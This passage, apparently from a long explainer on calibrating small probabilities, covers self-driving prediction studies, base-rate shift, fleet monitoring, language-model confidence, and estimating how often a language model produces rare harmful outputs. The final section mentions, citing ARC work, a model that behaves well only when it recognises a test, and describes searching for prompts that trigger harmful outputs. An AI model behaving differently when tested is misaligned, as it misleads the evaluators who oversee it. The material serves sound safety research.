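Experiments on cars have given mixed results. In *CCTR*, a 2024 conference paper, Cao, Chen and colleagues used temperature scaling to correct predictions of where other vehicles would go. The predictions were overconfident overall, but about 14% were underconfident, so the researchers trained a small network to choose a separate temperature for each prediction based on the surrounding traffic. They then measured how far the planned path was from the one a human driver had taken.

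With one predictor and planner, this path error fell from 8.6 to 4.6, while the ECE fell only from 0.157 to 0.134. Ordinary temperature scaling hardly changed the ECE (0.154) but lowered the path error to 6.7. Plans can therefore change a lot even when average calibration changes little. However, the planner treated an oval of "one variance" as the area where another vehicle might be. If this means one standard deviation of a two-dimensional Gaussian, the vehicle would be inside the oval only 39% of the time. Such a planner makes almost no use of tail probabilities, so the improvement can't show that making them more accurate helps.

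In the same year, researchers at the University of Toronto and the Toyota Research Institute found almost no effect. Ivanovic, Itkina and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, gave one planner predictions from HAICU, which uses all the class probabilities, and from Trajectron++, which doesn't:

| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU |
|---|---|---|
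| Error of the best of five predicted paths | 1.11 m | 0.96 m |
| Average distance of the plan from the human driver's path | 0.454 m | 0.449 m |
| Closest distance to another vehicle | 8.455 m | 8.476 m |

HAICU's predictions were clearly better, but the plans were nearly the same. Ivanovic and colleagues suggest several reasons. Most prediction errors involved vehicles that did not affect the car's safety. The two methods predicted the next moment equally well, and errors about the distant future disappeared when the planner ran again. Both versions also followed the same reference path to the same goal. The test returned the car to its recorded position after every step, so an early mistake could not lead to a worse one. The nearest vehicle was more than eight metres away on average, so the planner seldom had a difficult choice.

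The 2026 follow-up by Shah and colleagues let mistakes accumulate in a simulator, and HAICU then came out well ahead. They conclude that the quality of the predicted distributions matters more to this planner than the accuracy of the predicted positions. Their own figures for plans that look eight seconds ahead support this only in part:

| Prediction method | Log loss | ECE | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
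| HAICU | 1.95 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Constant velocity | 1,720 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Trajectron++ | 3.29 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

ECE doesn't distinguish between the methods. HAICU has the best log loss. The constant-velocity rule's uncertainty estimates are very poor by that measure, but it still led to much better driving than Trajectron++. The rule's predicted positions were the most accurate of the three at this range, which suggests that a planner can do well in ordinary traffic without knowing how wrong its predictions may be.

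#### Predicting whether a controller will stay safe

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, studied machines that a neural network controls directly from camera images. Their software predicts the probability that such a machine will still be safe some time later. They tested it on a simulated racing car, a simulated balancing pole and small real cars on a track.

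Recalibration reduced the ECE in 71 of 72 comparisons. For one predictor, the ECE fell from 0.072 to 0.008 on the racing car at the shortest of three time ranges, and from 0.28 to 0.075 on the small real cars at the longest. Yes/no predictions were much less useful. At the longest range, they labelled 34% to 54% of the racing car's unsafe situations as safe, depending on the model.

Mao and colleagues also put a statistical bound on the calibration error in each group of predictions. The average bound ranged from 0.04 for the pole to 0.09 for the racing car. If a bound of 0.04 applied to a predicted 0.01% chance of hitting a person, the true chance could be from 0 to 4%, and the right action could be to drive on, slow down or stop. The bounds are narrow enough to guide decisions only about common failures. The machines didn't act on the predictions in the study, so it's unknown from these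 results whether calibration would have prevented any failures.

#### Steering around a dummy

The most realistic test used a real car, a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform and an obstacle that hid the dummy until late. Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, built a planner that compares braking, steering within the lane and carrying on. For each option, it samples many possible positions of the pedestrian at each moment and calculates

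risk = severity of a collision × share of sampled positions that lead to one

The planner adds up the risk along each path and chooses the path with the lowest total. Severity depends on the speeds and masses, so a slower impact counts for less. Multiplying every collision probability by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking, so some kinds of miscalibration don't affect the choice, but errors about where the pedestrian is likely to go can change it.

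In simulation, Tolksdorf and colleagues compared this rule with one based on the distance to a single predicted path. When the pedestrian was on course for the middle of the bumper, the probabilistic rule made more correct decisions at every level of uncertainty. When the pedestrian was on course for the front corner, the two rules did about equally well if the software first checked one path, drawn at random from the possible ones, and calculated risks only if that path led to a collision. If the path missed the car, the software did not evaluate the others. Removing this check greatly improved the probabilistic rule.

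On the test track, the car drove at about 50 km/h. It avoided the dummy in 64.7% of runs where braking was the right response and in 88.2% of runs where only steering could still help. When the dummy passed close in front without being on a collision course, the car intervened needlessly half the time. These tests show that the planner works fast enough in a real vehicle, but they can't establish the value of calibration because Tolksdorf and colleagues ran the comparison with the simpler rule only in simulation. The dummy also stepped out on nearly every run, so the tests can't be used to check whether a predicted 0.01% is right.

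### What average driving data can reveal

Average scores may get worse when a car handles rare dangers better. Suppose that 100 of every million objects each have a true 0.5% probability of being a person, but the network assigns them 0.001%. The car drives past them, at an expected loss of 5 each. With correct probabilities it would stop, at an expected loss of almost 1 each, which reduces the total by about 400 per million objects.

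Human drivers in the recordings would probably pass almost all of these objects without stopping, since on average only one in 200 is a person. If each stop puts the planned path ten metres from the human one, the average distance between the two paths over a million objects rises by a millimetre. A researcher who scores plans by their resemblance to human driving would see a tiny deterioration, smaller than the five-millimetre difference in the Toyota comparison, where safety had really improved.

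Counting collisions would measure the right thing, but the fleet would have to pass about 20 million objects to encounter ten of the people concerned. The engineer can reduce the labeling to about 2,000 objects by running both versions of the network on the recordings and checking only the cases where they choose different actions. The fleet still has to do all the driving, and the comparison works only until the versions choose different actions, because after that the recording no longer matches what the car would have seen. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for robots by calibrating the object detector so that its guarantee still holds when the robot's own actions change what it encounters.

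Fleet data are needed to estimate how often an object with a given prediction is a person, but staged tests with a dummy can estimate how much harm slowing or steering prevents when it is one. The running example assumes this is 80%. If the true figure were only 40%, the car should start to slow at 0.0025% instead of 0.00125%, and should stop at about 0.16% instead of 0.49%.

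## Handling unfamiliar inputs and changes after deployment

Recordings and staged tests cover only situations that the fleet has already met or that somebody has thought of. A network's estimate of 0.01% is therefore valid only if the object is of a kind the network can handle. After the car goes on sale, it will meet objects that the network can't handle, and the roads will change.

### The floor under small probabilities

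Suppose that 1% of the objects rated at 0.01% are of a kind the network misjudges, and that 5% of those are people. The share of people among all objects with this rating is then

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.06%

The second term, 0.05%, acts as a floor. If the network had rated the same objects at 0.0001%, the share that are people would still be 0.05%. This floor is acceptable when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, because the threshold is then 0.1%. Once a miss is more than about 2,000 times as bad, the threshold lies below the floor. The car should then stop however low the rating is, and better calibration on familiar objects would not change that.

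The reasoning comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who applied it to scientific reports on possible catastrophes. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in 1,000. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

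The main example is the safety of particle colliders. One influential analysis used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk that a collider in New York State would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Two researchers did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than the analysis assumed, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. The researchers' corrected estimate was even lower, but it depended on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

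#### Estimating the floor

A calibration check on a random sample already counts the network's errors on the kinds of object in that sample, but the engineer still has to estimate how often the car will meet other kinds. One way is Good–Turing estimation, which uses the number of kinds that occur exactly once. If 300 of 100,000 independently sampled objects are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next object is of a new kind is about 0.3%. The engineer can then train the network without those 300 and count the people among them to whom it gives a near-zero probability of being a person. If there are six, or 2% of the 300, the floor for the predicted probability is about 2% of 0.3%, or 0.006%. The result depends on what the engineer counts as a kind, and it assumes that future roads resemble the sampled ones.

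Ord and colleagues also recommend looking at past error rates, separately for the theory, the model and the calculations. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. About 1–2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dose error. These figures come from other fields, but they make it hard to believe that a car's software has only a one in a million chance of containing a serious mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

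#### Whether the floor justifies constant alarm

Nobody can prove that the floor on the probability is zero, so a large enough loss would seem to justify stopping the car for everything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this objection in the debate about disasters caused by AI, and replies that the probabilities claimed there are far from tiny. The car's designer does face tiny probabilities and so needs a different answer.

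Ord and colleagues consider the risk that dropping a pencil could end the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the risks cancel. The car's risks are less symmetrical, because we know how failing to recognise a person could kill them. But needless stops can also kill, so the designer should add a floor to the estimated risk of both stopping and driving on.

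A second source of evidence can also lower the floor. If a laser scanner overlooks only 5% of the people whom the camera network misjudges, the floor falls from 0.05% to 0.0025%. This works only if the scanner and the camera network fail for different reasons, but heavy snow might cause both to fail.

### When only the base rate changes

Suppose the fleet moves to a district where the odds that an object is a person are three times as high. If people and harmless objects each look as they did before, the odds for every individual object triple too. A prediction of 0.04% should become 0.12%, and the car should stop where it used to drive on. In general, if the base rate changes from π to π′, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

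p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

The correction adds a constant to every logit, here ln 3 (about 1.1), as the correction for resampled training data does. The engineer can instead leave the predictions unchanged and lower the threshold from 0.1% to 0.033%.

Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, explains this with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an image is if it shows a person than if it doesn't. The ratio doesn't depend on how often people appear, so only the threshold has to change. His example is a diagnostic system trained in a specialist hospital, where referrals make a disease common, and then used in a family practice, where it raises too many false alarms. The correction doesn't fix existing errors. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, an error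 in the logit keeps its size, so a small probability that was half the true one is still about half the true one after the correction.

The condition that each class looks the same as before is hard to meet. It is most plausible when the class causes the image, as a tumour causes a shadow on a scan. It fails near a school if the additional people are mostly children, who are smaller than the people in the test data. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a partial check. A change in base rate alone leaves the AUC unchanged, so if the AUC differs by more than chance would explain, something else has changed too, although other changes can also leave the AUC the same.

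Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested the correction on 30 medical imaging tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They varied the class frequencies in the test data until the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error grew with the size of the change, and temperature scaling could not remove it. Adding a constant for each class and weighting the calibration data to match the new frequencies kept the error close to zero. On the 24 yes/no tasks, the average penalty for wrong decisions fell by 25%. However, the researchers changed the frequencies by dropping images at random, which guaranteed that the condition held. They also penalized both kinds of error equally, whereas in the car's case one is far worse than the other.

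#### Finding the new base rate without labels

An engineer may know that the base rate has changed but not by how much. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a procedure from 2002 that needs only unlabelled objects:

1. Start with the old base rate.
2. Correct every prediction for the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Take the average corrected prediction as the new estimate.
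4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The procedure relies on good calibration at the start. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need recalibrating first. Temperature scaling is a poor choice for this because it can leave the average prediction different from the true frequency. If the car's average prediction is 0.1% when 0.05% of objects are people, the first round doubles the estimated base rate even though the true rate hasn't changed.

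A change in appearance can make the procedure fail more dangerously. If fog makes people harder to see, their scores fall, and so does the average prediction. The procedure treats this as a sign that people have become rarer and lowers every probability further. Alsulaimawi's method continuously adjusts the base rate using cases that the network classifies with confidence, so it can also treat the network's errors as a real change in the base rate.

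### Why a change in appearance is harder

Snow, a new scanner or a new city can change how each class looks, and then no constant correction restores the right probabilities. Suppose that in clear weather the network gives 10,000 objects a 0.04% probability of being a person, and four of them are people. In snow, it also gives 0.04% to 50 people it would have rated at 5% in clear weather. The true share of people among objects rated 0.04% is now 54 in 10,050, or 0.54%, although the number of people on the road is the same.

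If the engineer has enough labelled objects seen in snow, she can raise the rating of the whole group to 0.54%, and the car will stop for all 10,050 objects. But the correction cannot separate the 50 people from the bags and posts, because the network no longer ranks the people higher. The correction may also be wrong for wet snow or a different camera.

### How calibration has held up in experiments

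The standard reference, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), tested networks on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on the original photographs, but its error rose steeply as the distortion got stronger. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the advantage of averaging did not come from size alone.

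Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary photographs. The newer ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, and that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

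The improvement came from two errors that partly cancelled. Unfamiliar images make a network's confidence too high for its accuracy, but these networks were initially underconfident. Recalibration on ordinary photographs removes that underconfidence, so it no longer offsets the overconfidence caused by unfamiliar images. For a newer network called EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.034 under the strongest distortion. Correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which lowers small probabilities. In bad weather, the car might therefore drive past an object it should have stopped for.

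The cancellation is also unreliable. When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on photographs of skin lesions and then distorted the images, calibration got worse for every network, including the newer designs.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration mostly on real changes, such as a different mammography scanner or a different way of staining tissue. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and averaging several of them helped further. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images, worked best, but it often made calibration worse for averaged models.

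Many of the methods that improved calibration under changed conditions harmed it under the original ones, as we would expect if they work by making predictions less extreme. Label smoothing, which was part of the best training method for models without later correction, sets a minimum for every probability, as shown earlier. A car might be safer in snow but stop needlessly on clear days. The ECE in all three studies covers only the most likely class, so we can't use it to estimate how common those stops would be at a threshold of 0.1%.

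### What ensembles and detectors do to low probabilities

Averaging several networks' probabilities can correct an estimate that is too low, if at least one network gives the danger a higher probability. Suppose four networks give an object 0.001% and the fifth gives it 1%. The average is 0.2%, and the car stops. The engineer has to average the probabilities themselves, because averaging the logits gives only 0.004%. However, one network in five can also cause a false alarm by overestimating the danger.

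The same averaging also lowers high probabilities. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, found that the averaged forecast was more accurate than its members but could look less well calibrated, because its confidence did not rise with its accuracy. An engineer can correct this by recalibrating the average. Roschewitz and colleagues found that recalibrating after averaging worked better on familiar data, but recalibrating each network before averaging worked better under changed conditions.

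An ensemble's average probability can't exceed the highest probability given by any member, so the ensemble fails when all its members make the same mistake. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) showed this in *Calibrated and uncertain?* using artificial data with two classes and two input numbers. Far from the training data, ensembles nearly always gave one class a probability of about 100% and the other almost 0%, with almost no estimated uncertainty. *Monte Carlo dropout*, a Bayesian approximation that runs one network repeatedly with parts switched off, did the same. A Gaussian process, a statistical method whose predictions return to a default where data are missing, gave about 50%.

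The networks behaved this way because they were built from common ReLU units. Far enough from the training data, such a network becomes a straight-line function of its inputs, so its logit keeps growing with distance and the smaller probability shrinks towards zero. Settings that avoided such extremes mostly produced networks that had learned badly. In one of the two main datasets, the extreme probabilities happened to be right, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their data. Ensembles may do better on photographs. When Ovadia and colleagues showed house numbers to networks trained on animals and vehicles, the ensembles spread their probabilities widely.

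A *detector of unfamiliar inputs* takes another approach. It measures how far an object lies from the training data, for example by its distance to the most similar training images, and leaves the network's probability alone. The engineer can use it to apply the floor only where it belongs. Take a million objects rated at 0.01%, with the floor from the start of this section, and a detector that flags 90% of the misjudged kinds and 2% of everything else:

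| Group | Objects | People | Share of people | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 28,800 | 452 | 1.6% | stop |
| Not flagged | 971,200 | 147 | 0.015% | drive on |

Driving past all one million objects has an expected loss of 599,000. Stopping for the flagged ones reduces the expected loss to about 175,000. The example assumes that the detector flags misjudged people as readily as misjudged bags, but it will not flag a person who looks like a familiar bag.

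Evidence on real images is less encouraging. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method that uses distance from the training data to choose a separate temperature for each image. It clearly improved calibration on mammograms, worsened it on tissue slides when used with some corrections, and had little effect on several other tasks. The engineer should therefore measure what share of the objects the detector flags as unfamiliar are dangerous, rather than assume it is 50%.

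### Monitoring the fleet

For each software version, each range of predictions and each condition such as night or rain, the operator should keep four counts:

- the objects that the cars met
- the sum of their predicted probabilities
- the objects that people checked afterwards, chosen at random
- the persons among those checked objects

The share of objects in each probability range, and the share that a detector flags, can be measured without checking the objects themselves and can reveal a change within hours. These shares can't show whether the danger has changed, so they are best used to decide where to check more objects.

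If an engineer applies an ordinary 5% test to each week's data, a perfectly calibrated network will fail two or three times a year. A *sequential test* avoids these repeated false alarms by keeping a running score. Suppose the predictions in one range average 0.05%, and the engineer wants to know if the true rate has risen to 0.2%. The score starts at 1. After checking each object, the engineer multiplies the score by the probability of that outcome if the true rate is 0.2%, divided by its probability if the true rate is 0.05%. The score quadruples when the object is a person, and falls to about a fifth after 1,000 harmless objects.

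If the predictions are right and the objects are independent, the score has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the engineer watches. If the true rate is 0.2%, the score reaches 100 after roughly 4,000 checked objects. About eight of those objects would be people, compared with the two the network predicted.

During a long quiet period, the score sinks close to zero and then takes a long time to recover. The usual solution, CUSUM, resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This makes false alarms inevitable, but in this example they should occur only about once in 200,000 checked objects. An alarm should lead first to caution, such as driving more slowly at night or returning to the previous software, and only then to a search for the cause.

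#### When acting hides the outcome

Suppose a hospital's model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat them because of the predictions and prevent half the cases, so the records show 100 cases instead of 200. If an engineer takes this as evidence that the model overestimates risk and recalibrates it to these records, the predictions will halve, doctors will treat fewer patients, and more will fall ill.

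The operator can avoid this problem by recording what each object was instead of whether the car hit it. A person is then still recorded as a person when the car stops in time. If the log contained only collisions, every successful stop would look like a false alarm.

Hospitals have a harder task, because nobody can see what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. They can compare predictions with outcomes among patients whose treatment did not depend on the model, or use a trial to estimate how many cases the treatment prevents. They must also check a random sample of low-risk patients. If only patients with high scores get a biopsy, cancers among the rest go unrecorded, and the low predictions seem more accurate than they are.

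### What the rules ask for

Regulators mostly set requirements for the finished product and leave calibration to the manufacturer. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose. Manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy and keep collecting data after the device goes on sale. The regulation sets no numerical standard for how closely predicted probabilities must match observed frequencies.

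In the United States, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the regulator approve a manufacturer's plan for later changes in advance. Under such a plan, the manufacturer could adjust a model to each new hospital's base rate without submitting a new application each time.

For fully automated vehicles, the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 mentions an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, and requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use. Like the American limit on catastrophic failures in large aeroplanes, discussed earlier, this target concerns how often harm may occur. Meeting it would not show that a car's probabilities are calibrated, just as Waymo's crash counts do not. A car with well-calibrated probabilities could also miss the target if its designers had given too little weight to the harm of hitting a person.

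## Getting and testing small probabilities with language models

A fleet operator could also describe a strange object to a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, and ask how likely the object is to be a person. The operator then has to decide how far to trust an answer such as 0.01%. A separate question is how often the model will produce something harmful, such as instructions for making a poison gas. Answering it takes different methods, because this probability describes the model's own behavior rather than the world.

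### Three ways to get a number

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. If the operator asks a yes-or-no question about whether a person is present, the *token probability* of "yes" can serve as the probability that one is. For an answer of several tokens, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) multiplies together each token's probability given the tokens before it. The probabilities of the permitted answers can add up to less than one, because the model might write something else.

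The probability a model gives to words other than "yes" and "no" matters when the probability of "yes" is near zero. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.01%, "no" has 1.99%, and the other 98% goes to openings such as "It" or "The". The car would drive on if it used the 0.01% directly. But "yes" has 0.5% of the probability given to the two permitted answers, which is high enough that the car should stop.

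Token probabilities can be extremely small without reaching zero. But training on text fits them to how often a word follows similar text, which may differ from how often an object matching the description is a person. Brom points out that neither this training nor later tuning on human preferences requires the probability of an answer to match how often that answer is right.

The model can also write a percentage as part of its answer, which *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes as the typical way to get a forecast from a language model. If the operator asks for whole percentages, the model can't give an answer between 0% and 1%, where the car's threshold of 0.1% lies. Asking for more decimals allows smaller numbers but gives the model no new evidence. The paper's method instead estimates a distribution of possible probabilities and reports its mean, which is the right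 summary for a single decision.

With *repeated sampling*, the operator asks the same question many times, lets the model choose its tokens at random and counts the answers. If all of 100 answers are "no", the rate of "yes" is probably below 3%, and it takes about 3,000 such answers to put it below 0.1%. Even then, the rate at which the model answers "yes" may differ from how often such objects are people, because repeating the question adds no new information about the object.

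All three numbers therefore need checking against outcomes. This is slow for forecasts of future events, because each question has only one outcome. Checking a forecast of 0.1% would again take about 3,000 independent questions with no "yes" among them. Ten questions about the same election would count as fewer than ten, because their outcomes are related.

### Confidence in diagnoses of rare diseases

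Medical records already contain the outcomes. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave language models the recorded findings of 2,000 patients, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for five possible diagnoses with a confidence for each. They compared diseases that affect at least one person in 100,000 with rarer ones, which they call ultra-rare. The largest of their eight small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gave these results:

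| Measure for the top diagnosis | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| AUC of token likelihood | 0.79 | 0.36 |

If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was roughly 80% in both groups, although it was right about a tenth as often in the second group. The last row means that a correct ultra-rare diagnosis had a higher token likelihood than a wrong one only 36% of the time. A hospital that kept the answers with the highest likelihood would tend to keep the wrong ones. The same model's stated confidence was far too high, but it was usually higher for correct ultra-rare answers than for wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.9. For two smaller models, ranking answers by stated confidence was little better than chance.

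These figures concern confidence in the top diagnosis. The study did not test small probabilities for unlikely diagnoses, but the two are related. If the probabilities of all diseases added up to 100%, a top diagnosis at 80% would leave 20% for all the others. In about 96% of ultra-rare cases, the correct diagnosis was among those others, so their combined probability would be almost five times too low.

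Recalibration could correct that total, but the doctor still would not know which alternative to investigate. Jiang and colleagues give a limit on how much any measure of confidence can help a model choose which cases to answer. If the model is right in a share p of all cases and answers only a share c of them, its accuracy on the cases it answers is at most p/c. The best of the eight small models was right in 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, so if it answered only 10% of them, its accuracy could not exceed 46%, however well those cases were chosen.

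Larger models did better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right in 22.4% of the ultra-rare cases for which it returned an answer, so the Qwen figures don't represent the best current models. The fall in accuracy is partly due to a few well-known diseases that dominate the less rare group. When each disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy falls by a factor of 2 to 6 instead of 9 to 25.

A program that uses no language model and compares findings with curated disease profiles was right in 25.6% of ultra-rare cases. The true figure could be as low as 5.2%, because one curator wrote most of the patient records and many of the profiles. The gap between the program's two highest scores predicted whether it was right much better than the highest score alone. The program was right in 81% of cases in the top tenth by gap, compared with 46% in the top tenth by highest score.

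But the gap cancels anything all the candidates share, including evidence that none of them fits. When Jiang and colleagues removed the relevant documents from a separate search task, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting that no correct answer remained. For the car, a large gap between "bag" and "post" would be weak evidence that the object is either.

### An audit of models built for decisions

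Some newer models, called *typed decision models*, avoid leftover probability. They take a description, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option, with the probabilities adding up to one. Brom tested two of them, the commercial Jev 1.13 and the openly available Laya, mainly on spoken commands with five possible meanings each.

The cost-loss rule also applies to such a model, where the danger is a model error and the protection is human review. If a wrong automatic action costs 100 times as much as a review, the system should act without review only when its confidence is above 99%. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold is 99.9%.

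An extreme cost ratio therefore puts the threshold in the tail, where Brom reports that correcting a decision model with a single temperature failed. The temperatures in the audit ranged from 0.40 to 1.77, and the lowest shows how this can happen. With two options, a temperature of 0.40 turns a 5% chance of error into 0.06%. At a cost ratio of 100:1, the system would then act alone where it used to ask for a review. If the true chance of error were 2%, acting alone would cost as much as two reviews on average, so the correction would have doubled the cost of those cases, even though it might work well for others.

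Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which causes a different problem. About three quarters of its answers give one option exactly 1.00 and the others zero. Temperature scaling cannot change a zero, because its logarithm is minus infinity. A reported 1.00 can mean any probability from 99.5% up, so at a ratio of 1,000:1 the system cannot distinguish a case it should decide alone from one with five times the acceptable chance of error.

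Reporting a probability to more decimal places would not make it reliable. Brom found that a single typing error could change a decision even when its probability was 0.9999. Evaluations of Jev also conflict. Brom cites one that found it well calibrated on 37 datasets, and another that found it so underconfident that, when some errors matter more than others, acting on its probabilities could be worse than acting on its top answer.

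Brom also tested thresholds meant to guarantee a minimum accuracy. The guarantee failed in 147 of 190 evaluations when the threshold only just met the target on the calibration data. With Learn then Test, described earlier, it held in all 190, but it failed in two of six cases on newly collected examples. A 95% accuracy guarantee from a threshold set for Jev in English held in only 8 of 51 other combinations of language and country.

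### Estimating a model's own rare outputs

Even a perfectly calibrated language model could occasionally write something dangerous. *Low probability estimation* asks how often this would happen. The engineer specifies a distribution D of inputs x, a model M and a yes/no test C of its output, and tries to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

If a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain none that trigger it. The estimate is then zero, whether the true probability is one in ten billion or a billion times smaller. Such small probabilities matter because a popular model may answer billions of queries, and because people can search for inputs that make it fail. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the AI safety group Alignment Research Center, adds the case of a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

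#### Sampling where the danger is

*Importance sampling* applies the importance weighting described earlier to a model's inputs. The engineer draws inputs from a second distribution that makes the rare output more common, and weights each input by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the second. The estimated probability of the rare output is the sum of the weights of the inputs that produced it, divided by the number of inputs tested.

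Suppose one prompt in a million contains a certain word, and a tenth of those prompts produce the harmful output. The true probability is one in ten million. The engineer tests 1,000 prompts, half of them with the word, so each of those 500 has a weight of 0.000002. About 50 produce the output, and the estimate is

50 × 0.000002 / 1,000 = 0.0000001

which is correct. Ordinary sampling would need ten million prompts to find one example on average. But if a second, unknown word also triggers the output, the 500 other prompts will probably not contain it, and the estimate will be too low.

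*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton of ARC, describes two ways to automate the search for prompts that produce a rare output. One method measures how much each possible token, at each position, raises the logit of the target output, and then samples the helpful tokens more often. The other changes a prompt one token at a time in a random walk that favours prompts with a high target logit. The second method can find combinations of tokens that produce the output together, such as when the output appears only if the last two tokens are the same.

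#### Extrapolating from inside the model

*Activation extrapolation* can estimate the probability of an output without finding an example of it. The engineer runs the model on ordinary inputs, records some of its internal values and fits a distribution to them. The simplest version records how far the target's logit lies below the highest logit, then uses a normal curve to estimate how often the gap would close. If the average gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the gap has to shrink by five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.00003%. A small error in the fit can change this estimate greatly. With a standard deviation of 2.2, the probability would be almost ten times as high.

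*Quadratic logit decomposition* splits the model's last internal activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 inputs, and the estimated probability is the share of combinations that would produce the target.

Suppose the target requires an unusual value in both parts, and each of these values occurs in one input in 10,000. The sample contains about seven inputs with each value, and the combinations give an estimate of one in 100 million for both. If the parts are independent, that estimate is right, even though the sample probably contains no input with both values. If the two values always occur together, the true probability is one in 10,000. Parts can depend on each other in this way even when they are uncorrelated.

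### The test on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on language models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any chatbot. They used eight kinds of random input, such as English words or fragments of computer code. For each kind and each model, they chose 256 target tokens that the model ranked first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Every method could run the model about 65,000 times. The reference probabilities came from about 4.3 billion runs. A one-in-a-billion output appears only about four times in that many runs, so the smallest reference probabilities are rough.

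Both kinds of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the normal curve. The normal curve barely beat giving every target the same probability. Of the two kinds of importance sampling, the token-by-token method worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

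This ranking used information that an engineer with a real system would not have. Many estimates were zero, which the Itakura–Saito loss cannot score, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. Parulekar and Liu compared the methods without this adjustment and found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest targets. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros, but its estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest targets.

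Parulekar and Liu's own method draws artificial activations from a distribution fitted to real ones. It keeps those closest to producing the target, replaces the rest with altered copies of the ones it kept, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth in each of seven rounds, the estimate is one in ten million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. It still made some large underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to the fitted distribution.

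ARC prefers activation extrapolation in the long run, even though it did worse in the original test. ARC's main example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that can't feasibly be reversed. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Training a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output could also make that output rarer. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad examples and training on them, which developers already do, but activation extrapolation could offer new ways to do it.

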